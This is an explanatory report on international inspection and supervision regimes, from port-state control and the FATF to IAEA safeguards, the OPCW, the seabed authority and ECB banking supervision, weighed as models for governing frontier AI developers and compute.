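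European governments took a different approach after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978. In 1982, fourteen maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors check a ship's certificates and condition, and can detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. The members carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 per cent ended in detention in 2023. Similar groups cover most of the world's other coasts.

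The Paris group has long ranked flags on a white, grey or black list, using three years of results. Its method allows for chance. It takes 7 per cent as the normal detention rate and calculates two limits for a flag whose ships had *N* inspections:

black limit = 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

white limit = 0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)

For 100 inspections, the limits are 11.7 and 2.3 detentions, so a flag with 12 or more goes on the black list, one with two or fewer goes on the white list, and one in between goes on the grey list. For 1,000 inspections, the limits are 83.8 and 56.2, so a detention rate of 8.4 per cent is enough for the black list. The threshold is higher for a small registry, at 12 per cent for 100 inspections, because a few unlucky inspections could otherwise put it on the black list.

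The lists affect owners directly. Inspectors rate a ship's risk using its flag's record, its age and type, and the records of its owner and classification society. They inspect a high-risk ship every five or six months and a low-risk ship every two or three years. The EU's 2009 directive on port inspection bans a ship with a black-listed flag from EU ports after a third detention within three years. The first ban lasts at least three months. An owner can still choose a lax registry, but the ship will spend more time in port and may lose customers.

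This gives registries a reason to compete on quality as well as price. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have generally been on the white list for years, so an open registry can be safe. Inspectors also judge the ship itself, so whether it passes can depend on how careful its owner is and not only on its flag's record. ICAO's audits do not check individual companies in this way.

Port inspection doesn't work on ships that can avoid the inspecting country's ports. Since Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have joined a "shadow fleet" that carries the oil mainly to Asia. Many moved to small registries such as Gabon's, and moved again when a registry expelled them. Some fly the flag of a country that never registered them. European inspectors can seldom reach these ships, although they pass close to European coasts.

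For AI, the nearest thing to a port is a large data centre. A developer must use one for its training run, and the operator can ask for a licence before the run starts, just as a port can ask for a ship's papers. The state where the data centre stands could inspect the run wherever the developer had chosen to put its headquarters, which is the equivalent of a ship's flag. It could also share results with other host states, so that a developer refused in one country could not just go to another. Two differences weaken the comparison. Google and other developers own their data centres, which is like a shipping company owning the port. Also, a ship needs a port on every voyage, but a developer needs a very large cluster mainly for training. Afterwards it can run copies of the model on smaller systems in many countries.

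### How the FATF makes banks enforce its standards

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty, and it has no power over any bank. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its 40 recommendations, either as members or through regional partner bodies. The recommendations require states to make banks identify their customers, find out who really owns a company and report suspicious payments.

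In FATF evaluations, experts from other governments rate each state's laws and, separately, 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A state with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, it can end up on the "grey list", with an agreed plan of reforms and regular reviews until it completes them. The FATF does not ask anyone to punish grey-listed countries. For the worst cases, which go on the "black list", it asks members to apply extra checks or take countermeasures. At the end of 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

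Banks do so anyway, as Julia Morse shows in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021). Suppose a country joins the grey list. A bank in London raises its risk rating for clients there, asks them for more documents, and may charge more or close accounts that earn little. Banks in the listed country then find foreign business slower and more expensive, so they press their finance ministry for reform. Morse finds that listed governments criminalized terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted ones. In her account, the pressure varies because a country that depends on foreign capital has more to lose than one largely cut off from it.

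The best-known estimate of how gray-listing affects capital inflows comes from Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), which used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries also differ from others in growth, debt, political stability and many other factors that affect investment, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select which ones to control for. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. When they estimated each type of flow separately, the falls were 3.0 per cent of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9 per cent for portfolio investment and 3.6 per cent for other flows such as bank loans. These add up to 9.5 per cent, more than the estimated total, which is a sign of how imprecise the estimates are.

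The estimated effect is very large, but it calls for caution because the FATF does not list countries at random. Investors may already have been leaving because of the same weak institutions that led to the listing, and no set of controls can rule this out. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) looked at payments between banks instead, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer, and found little evidence of an effect on trade. Listing probably does hurt countries, but the IMF paper's figure should not be assumed to apply to all of them.

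### Paper compliance and the cost to poor states

Governments have responded to this pressure mainly by changing their laws. In a 2022 review of its own system, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet of the 120 countries it had evaluated, 97 per cent scored low or moderate on how well their banks and other businesses prevented laundering in practice. The gap is similar to the one in ICAO's audits, but wider.

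*Global Shell Games* (2014) describes a direct test of what firms do in practice. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure from international lists for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The lists may therefore have changed firms' behaviour in the places they targeted, while weak practice continued in countries unlikely to be listed. FATF evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2016, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list.

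Money-laundering rules hurt poor countries disproportionately. A bank that earns little from clients in a small economy may find it cheaper to leave than to check them all. This "de-risking" cuts off honest businesses and families along with criminals. In 2013, Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest money-transfer company serving Somalia, where many households lived on money from relatives abroad. Somalia's government could do little about it because it barely had a banking regulator to reform.

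In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review, and it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and it gives them up to two years to improve first. An AI organisation could adopt a similar rule from the start, since a state with no frontier developer and no large data centre can do little harm by lacking an AI inspectorate. The main reason to assess such a state would be that a developer might move there.

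Chip suppliers and compute providers could play the part in AI that banks play in money-laundering rules, because they are few and almost every developer needs them. But banks avoid grey-listed countries because they risk large American penalties if they handle forbidden money, and few international banks can do without access to US dollars. American authorities have imposed penalties of more than a billion dollars on banks, including $1.9 billion on HSBC in 2012. The American rule on remote access to chips begins to put compute providers in a similar position. However, it enforces American policy towards particular countries, and no international body has assessed whether those countries supervise AI well.

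The states that matter most would be the hardest to list. Mexico promised its regulator more money and staff because its airlines needed the American market, and small financial centres changed their laws because their banks needed dollars. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which have the two largest domestic markets. If an assessor found that either country's AI regulator was failing, other governments could refuse its models, but they would give up much of the world's best AI.

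## What do regimes that reach individual firms and sites show?

Some international bodies, unlike ICAO, deal directly with sites or companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into plants, but neither can punish the owner. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with mining companies and can cancel them. The European Central Bank (ECB) can fine a bank or withdraw its licence. The ECB has by far the most power over companies, but it covers only 21 countries. Each of the other bodies has more than 170 members.

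### Accounting for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. This duty does not apply to the five recognised nuclear powers. The IAEA makes the safeguards agreement with the state, not with the company that runs a reactor or fuel plant. The company keeps records, its government sends reports to the agency in Vienna, and inspectors visit the plant to check them. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They make roughly 3,000 such checks a year at more than 1,300 sites.

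Material accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 546 kg. It can't account for 4 kg, which could mean theft or imprecise measurement. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. At a large reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals at such plants, and are present nearly all the time.

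Accounting can't reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about every six months and found all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA access to any site in the country. Inspectors then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they'd had no right to enter on routine inspections. They also learned that the war had stopped a crash project to turn the declared fuel into a bomb between two inspections. Iraq had started the project after invading Kuwait in August 1990.

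In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel and the manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take swabs, because traces of enriched uranium are hard to clean away. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme. An AI treaty that checked only the training runs developers report would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

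In Iran's case, IAEA inspections gave governments reliable information, but the agency can't impose penalties, and the most powerful governments decided how to respond. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how inspectors' findings go to a 35-member board, which can refer a state to the Security Council. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in a 2015 agreement with six powers. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended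 cooperation with the inspectors.

Within the EU, a nuclear company also answers to the European Commission. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, companies report their stocks directly to the Commission, which can warn them, take away their nuclear material or put them under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under administration for failing to account properly for enriched uranium that went to the United States, whereas the IAEA could only have complained to the German government.

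### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Its drafters modeled the OPCW on the IAEA, but its inspectors deal with a much larger and more varied industry. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into some inks but can be turned into mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into three schedules by risk, and also sets rules for plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

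Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that handles more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report this to its national authority, an office that every member state has to designate. The authority passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which chooses the sites to inspect. The OPCW gives the government 120 hours' notice before inspecting an ordinary organic chemical plant. National officials escort the inspectors, who normally stay for no more than a day.

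In 2019, before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 241 inspections of this kind:

- 11 at sites with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous
- 42 at Schedule 2 sites and 19 at Schedule 3 sites
- 169 at plants making other organic chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could have inspected roughly 5,000 sites and reached about one in twenty. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits yearly inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five inspections, one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, one for every 50. This means that the countries with the largest industries can have the smallest share of their sites inspected. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to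 visit and could probably manage without such a limit.

If a company refuses to let inspectors in, its government has to deal with the refusal. Under American law, the officials escorting the inspectors then need a warrant, and the president can refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. A refusal by the president might put the United States in breach of the convention, but the company would have done nothing illegal.

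Members also have a much stronger power that they have never used. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment, but it can't refuse the visit. One likely reason members haven't used this power is that the accuser might have to reveal its intelligence. The host can also delay access for several days, so the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. When Syria used chemical weapons, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead, and members later suspended some of Syria's rights. The power may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

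### Why the OPCW can't inspect an AI developer

In a March 2026 report on AI, the OPCW warned that tools for planning chemical syntheses and predicting toxicity could make harmful chemicals easier to design. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, notes that the organisation wants AI companies to work with it but has no way to make them. It can't demand test results from a company in San Francisco or insist on seeing a new model before release.

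The OPCW's inspection rights depend on the presence of certain chemicals or of plants that make them, and an AI developer usually has neither. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids its members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons and requires them to extend its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory. A national government could cite this duty to make developers test their models for chemical risks, but the convention doesn't mention such tests, and other members would struggle to prove that it requires them.

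Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for specialists in chemical and other weapons. Sofi compares this work to that of treaty inspectors, except that company managers can overrule or dismiss the specialists. He wants developers to submit weapons-related evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. The OPCW has the chemistry expertise but would also need experts on AI models. It would need very secure storage too, because a full account of how a model helped someone make a nerve agent would itself be dangerous.

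### Contracts to explore the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage" of humankind. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there. A council of 36 states makes most of the important decisions, with advice from a commission of 41 experts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A company needs a member state to sponsor it. It then signs a contract with the Authority that gives it the exclusive right to explore a particular area for an initial 15 years. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) counts 31 exploration contracts at the end of January 2026.

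The sponsor and the Authority both supervise the company. The sponsor must have laws that make the company comply, but a 2011 advisory opinion treated this as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee of compliance. The Authority can fine a company for a serious breach, or suspend or end its contract. Except in emergencies, it must first give the company a reasonable chance to exhaust its legal remedies. The company can take the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

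The Authority has not yet allowed anyone to mine. It began drafting rules for commercial mining in 2014, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration* (2026) reports that the rules are still far from finished. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or precautionary pause, mainly because scientists know little about life on the deep seabed.

### The Metals Company's turn to the United States

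The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that is rich in metal-bearing nodules. Nauru (officially Naoero since July 2026) sponsors one subsidiary, NORI, and Tonga sponsors the other, TOML. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

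In March 2025 The Metals Company announced it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States never ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has its own 1980 law for American companies that want to mine the international seabed. Congress meant that law to be temporary while states negotiated the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. A new subsidiary, TMC USA, then applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for rights to many of the areas where NORI and TOML already held rights from the Authority.

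The US government considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, which any state may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, calls any unilateral mining a violation of international law, and the European Commission also disputes the American position. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that at least seven companies had applied to NOAA since April 2025. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies hold or seek under American law cover about half as much seabed as those under contract with the Authority. Some claims overlap with existing contracts, areas that the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries, or each other.

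The Authority has found it hard to respond. In July 2025 its council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In June 2026 NORI and TOML brought the first cases by companies to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, arguing that they did not know the basis for the suspicions against them. The Authority argued that the chamber could not review its discretion. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains, the judges replied on 18 July that due process is separate from how the Authority uses its discretion. They ordered the Authority to clarify its questions and procedures and to give the companies a reasonable time to answer, but refused to suspend the inquiries. They have not yet decided whether the Authority violated the companies' rights.

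Two days later the council extended NORI's contract for five years. NORI had met the conditions for renewal, and many council members treated the inquiry as a separate procedure, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent". The Metals Company can therefore keep its position with the Authority while it seeks an American permit for the same seabed. It can do both because the Authority's contracts are with NORI and TOML, and a sister company applied for the American permit. The council was still arguing in 2026 about how far the new mining rules should make parent companies liable. An AI licence would have the same gap unless it covered the whole corporate group.

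The American permit is still some way off. In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and TMC USA did so almost immediately. It also enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) records. In May NOAA certified a separate TMC USA application for exploration only. Two conservation groups sued in September. In Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they complained that NOAA had withheld relevant documents from the public.

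On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision will probably concern certification, a finding that the company has the money, technology and plans to do the work, rather than the permit itself. NOAA's announcement, carried in Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), describes certification as the next step. An environmental impact statement comes after that. At the start of December 2026, nobody had begun commercial mining in any ocean.

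So far, a non-member has weakened the Authority's monopoly without destroying it. The Authority's members still support its exclusive mandate, and The Metals Company still thought NORI's contract worth renewing. Members also have some influence over companies that work with American licensees. Two member governments could regulate Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch offshore firm that has agreed to supply TMC USA's technology. Legal 500 warns that companies face risks under other countries' laws, though no government has yet used those laws to stop a supplier.

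The Authority has also been slow to make its rules. Members who want more research have good reasons not to rush, but delaying rules prevents an activity only as long as nobody else offers a licence. If an international AI authority spent twelve years on its licensing conditions, developers would have a strong reason to look for a government that would license them instead.

### How the European Central Bank supervises banks

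Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. A bank normally comes under direct supervision if it meets any one of these tests:

- It has assets above €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20 per cent of its home country's GDP, and are at least €5 billion.
- It is among the three largest banks in its country.
- It has assets above €5 billion and does more than a fifth of its business in other participating countries.
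- It has asked for or received direct help from the euro area's rescue fund.

In early 2025, 114 banking groups met at least one test, and together they held more than 80 per cent of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks. For each large bank, the ECB leads a team that includes supervisors from the countries where the bank operates, so the ECB can use their knowledge of local law and business.

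The ECB also has powers over the smaller banks. It grants and withdraws every bank's licence, usually after a national authority has prepared the file, and it can take over the supervision of any small bank if it thinks this necessary. It can fine a directly supervised bank up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover for breaking EU banking rules that apply directly. A bank can ask an internal board to review a decision and can then challenge it in the EU's courts.

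L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, went to court to seek an exception to the size limit. Its assets were well above €30 billion, but it argued that its business was safe enough for German supervisors to oversee. The EU's courts rejected the argument in 2017 and 2019. A bank that wants an exception has to show that ECB supervision would be inappropriate, not just that national supervision would be good enough. The rule may place some safe banks under more supervision than they need, but it keeps most of them from negotiating an exemption. A treaty that set a spending or compute threshold for AI developers could handle exceptions in the same way.

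European governments had resisted such a transfer of power for years, but changed their minds because of the debt crisis that began in 2010. Governments borrowed heavily to rescue their banks, while the banks lost money on bonds issued by those same governments. Losses at Irish banks helped push Ireland into an international rescue in 2010, and Spain asked for help with its banks in June 2012. Later that month, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into failing banks once a single supervisor was in place. National supervisors had often been reluctant to expose problems at important domestic banks, and countries that might have to pay, Germany above all, wanted someone other than a bank's own government to check it first.

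Governments didn't need a new treaty to give the ECB these tasks, because the existing EU treaties already allowed it by unanimous vote. Germany also obtained a threshold high enough to keep most of its local savings banks under national supervision. The rescue fund never used its power to put money directly into a bank, but the ECB kept its supervisory powers. Sweden and the United Kingdom, then an EU member, stayed outside the arrangement.

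Some evidence suggests that central supervision made large banks more careful. In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (2020), Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues used loan records from 15 European credit registers and found that ECB supervision reduced lending to very risky firms. The result warrants some caution because several of the researchers worked at the ECB and the supervised banks differ in size from the others.

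The division of responsibilities has also left gaps. The ECB supervised the finances of the Latvian bank ABLV, but money-laundering supervision remained national. In 2018, ABLV collapsed within weeks of the US Treasury accusing it of large-scale laundering. The EU has since created an anti-laundering authority that will start supervising some of the riskiest financial firms directly in 2028.

The banking model would suit frontier AI in one respect, because the companies that matter most are few and easy to name. An authority could supervise perhaps a dozen developers itself and leave thousands of smaller firms to national regulators. But the euro countries already shared a currency, a central bank and a court, and they had just seen how badly weak supervision in one country could harm the others. The United States and China share none of these, and no AI accident has yet done them comparable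 harm.

### Can inspectors count AI as they count uranium?

Many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" assume that nuclear methods would carry over, but critics reply that AI is much more general than nuclear technology and much easier to copy. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, heavy and difficult to make. Copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the owner's stock will find nothing missing. The same model can help one user write a tax return and another break into a hospital's computers.

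Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so attempts to restrict who can build them will eventually fail. They would rather governments strengthen defences, such as software security, that help no matter who has the model.

*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that governments can control the supply of advanced chips, as they did with uranium and plutonium. According to CNAS, 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons, which suggests that states can spread a technology's benefits without spreading its most dangerous use. But alliances, cost and public opinion also kept countries from building bombs, so safeguards alone do not explain why only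 nine have them.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Suppose a provider starts the year with 100,000 advanced chips, receives 20,000, scraps 5,000 and can show inspectors 112,000 at the end. Exactly 3,000 are missing, with no measurement error. In about 100 days, those 3,000 chips could train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The number of missing chips that should worry an inspector changes as algorithms and chips improve. The IAEA has been able to use 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark for decades because physics determines how much a bomb needs. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its benchmark often, perhaps every year, and states would argue over each revision. Inspectors would also need some other way to check how data centres use their chips, because counting the chips can't show this.

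A trained model may be more like a biological weapon than a nuclear one, since it can be copied easily, much as a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. They add that the United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI developers would probably raise the same objection to inspections of their weights or code. They would have less reason to object to a chip count, which shows how much computing power a company has but not how its models work.

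## Should there be one international body or several?

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded and many people expected several overlapping ones. This dispute is about how to divide authority among institutions, which is a separate question from whether that authority covers companies as well as states.

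Cihon and his co-authors, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, weigh six considerations. They think political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either one body or several. They support each point with examples from earlier regimes, though some of these examples provide less support than they seem to.

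### Six considerations and their precedents

The main attraction of a central body is that it has the political power to settle conflicts between rules. Environmental treaties have no such body. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), although these are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took until 2016 to resolve this serious contradiction, but they did so within the specialised ozone treaty, by agreeing to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, mention studies which found that the Montreal Protocol had done much more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit warming gases.

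The WTO is a strong central body, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A powerful AI body with a mainly commercial purpose might similarly discourage safety rules elsewhere. The WTO's strength also depended on its largest member. Its Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

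The efficiency argument for a single body is stronger. Hundreds of environmental agreements have their own meetings, secretariats and reporting duties, and poorer states struggle to keep up with them. Pratt (2015) found in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* that two regional organisations, APEC and the ASEAN Regional Forum, ran separate workshops in Asia on preventing cyberterrorism at about the same time. Several AI bodies would also compete for a small number of machine-learning experts. But if a single body held separate talks on every subject, a small delegation still couldn't attend them all.

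The evidence that central bodies are slow comes mainly from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26 per cent under the GATT, the agreement that preceded the WTO. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree cuts of 38 per cent. Both negotiations took place under the GATT, so centralisation can't explain the difference. The later one involved more countries and harder subjects. Among environmental treaties, the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force, whereas the Montreal Protocol took effect less than sixteen months after governments adopted it.

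A central body may also be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. And it gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon, Maas and Kemp cite corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, but the example is doubtful. A 2011 independent review criticised how the organisation handled conflicts of interest but found no evidence that companies had swayed its decisions. Having several institutions doesn't prevent corporate capture, since the richest companies can afford to send people to all of them.

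States that want both wide membership and strict rules will often have to give up one of them. *Paris*, a discussion paper from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, describes how the 2015 climate agreement succeeded as a compromise, with vague obligations and wide discretion for governments. Negotiators kept the legal duties light partly so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left twice, even though the other parties had accepted weaker rules partly to include it.

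Smaller agreements might attract states that would refuse a comprehensive one. Some scholars claim that the Asia-Pacific Partnership, an American-led group on clean technology, did this for climate policy. Keohane and Victor rate it less highly, pointing out that parts of the Bush administration opposed any effort to limit warming and that few people found the benefits on offer credible.

Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the result one wants. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. This led to stricter rules, so forum shopping doesn't always weaken regulation, but it favoured the states that were already powerful. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic. When talks in one forum stalled, sympathetic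 governments negotiated a ban, the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, in another, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

Separate institutions may also learn to coordinate. In trade, the GATT and many regional and sectoral agreements came together in the WTO over decades. But the GATT had been at the centre since 1947, so this is weak evidence that scattered bodies can organise themselves. Keohane and Victor date the end of the largely integrated trade regime to around 2000.

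In most of these cases, the interests of powerful states explain the result better than the number of institutions does. Cihon, Maas and Kemp acknowledge this possibility when they warn that centralisation may solve the wrong problem.

### Why climate policy has no single regime

Keohane and Victor give three reasons why governments built a regime complex for climate change instead of a single regime. First, cutting emissions, helping poor countries adapt and paying for research are different problems, and it is very hard to write one agreement that covers them all. Second, states with similar interests form clubs that benefit their own members, and they see little reason to bargain those benefits away. Third, governments started at different times. The EU built its own laws around Kyoto's binding targets, so switching to another approach would have been difficult.

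They conclude that attempts at a comprehensive regime will probably fail and may distract governments from more practical work. But they do not think that a collection of institutions works well automatically. They judge it by six criteria:

- coherence, meaning that its parts support one another
- accountability
- effectiveness
- determinacy, meaning rules clear enough for companies to plan long-term investments
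- sustainability, meaning that only a large shock would upset it
- epistemic quality, meaning that the rules fit the science and can change with it

In the Belfer Center's summary of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, the climate arrangements of the time score low on all six criteria. Keohane and Victor therefore defend the regime complex as the best politically possible option, which is a weaker claim than saying it worked.

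The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for AI. It argues that governments need to make progress on scientific understanding, access to the technology and military use at the same time, and that different institutions can work on each. Membership can vary by subject, so that China joins some talks while allies go further among themselves in others. Governments can also begin with non-binding agreements when a treaty isn't possible. The Endowment acknowledges that institutions may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that a dissatisfied state can set up a rival body.

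A patchwork of agreements may work less well for AI than for climate change. Every cut in emissions helps a little, even if some countries do nothing. Keohane and Victor contrast this with cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which one country could do alone, so the task is to prevent it. The most dangerous AI models pose a similar problem. Agreements that cover 90 per cent of emissions achieve most of their purpose, but if they cover nine out of ten frontier developers, they may fail because of the tenth. A central body would solve this only if the tenth developer's government joined it, and the United States has been hostile to the idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

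### How institutions divide the work without a superior

Institutions can avoid conflict even if nobody is in charge of them all. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), Pratt studies "deference", in which one organisation accepts another's authority on an issue. In 2002, for example, APEC declared that its members were implementing the UN Security Council's resolutions on terrorism.

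Pratt collected more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that work on counter-terrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He coded them on a scale from 1, for a passing mention of another organisation, to 5, for explicit acceptance of its authority. Deference was uncommon but regular. In an average year, an organisation deferred to any given other organisation in its field in about 6 per cent of its documents.

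Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to specialise in different parts of a subject. In counter-terrorism, for instance, ICAO works on aviation security while other bodies deal with terrorist finance. It is hard to tell whether deference causes this specialisation or results from it. Organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with more powerful members. This link between power and deference holds in all three versions of Pratt's statistical model, but in one version none of his three measures of efficiency is statistically significant. Deference can therefore produce order, though probably one that suits strong states.

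Pratt's earlier working paper found that organisations coordinate their rules more when they share many members and when a large central organisation gives them a common point of reference. A central AI organisation might therefore be useful even without the power to command the others.

A framework that Pratt later helped to develop compares regime complexes by hierarchy and differentiation. Hierarchy depends on whether the institutions accept the lead of one that can direct them or that the main governments consistently favour. Differentiation is how far the institutions specialise by task or region. The framework predicts that states will change their policies most when a regime complex scores high on both scales, as financial regulation does, with more than 20 specialised bodies under the Financial Stability Board. It predicts the least change in biodiversity, which scores low on both.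 Peacekeeping, where the UN leads but organisations overlap, should fall in between, as should climate, where institutions specialise but none leads.

Most of these predictions held when researchers tested them on eight regime complexes. The main exception was the euro crisis. Lenders with overlapping tasks and no leader obtained more reform than the framework predicted, because governments had made them work together. The test was not very strict, since the researchers classified both the structures and the outcomes themselves.

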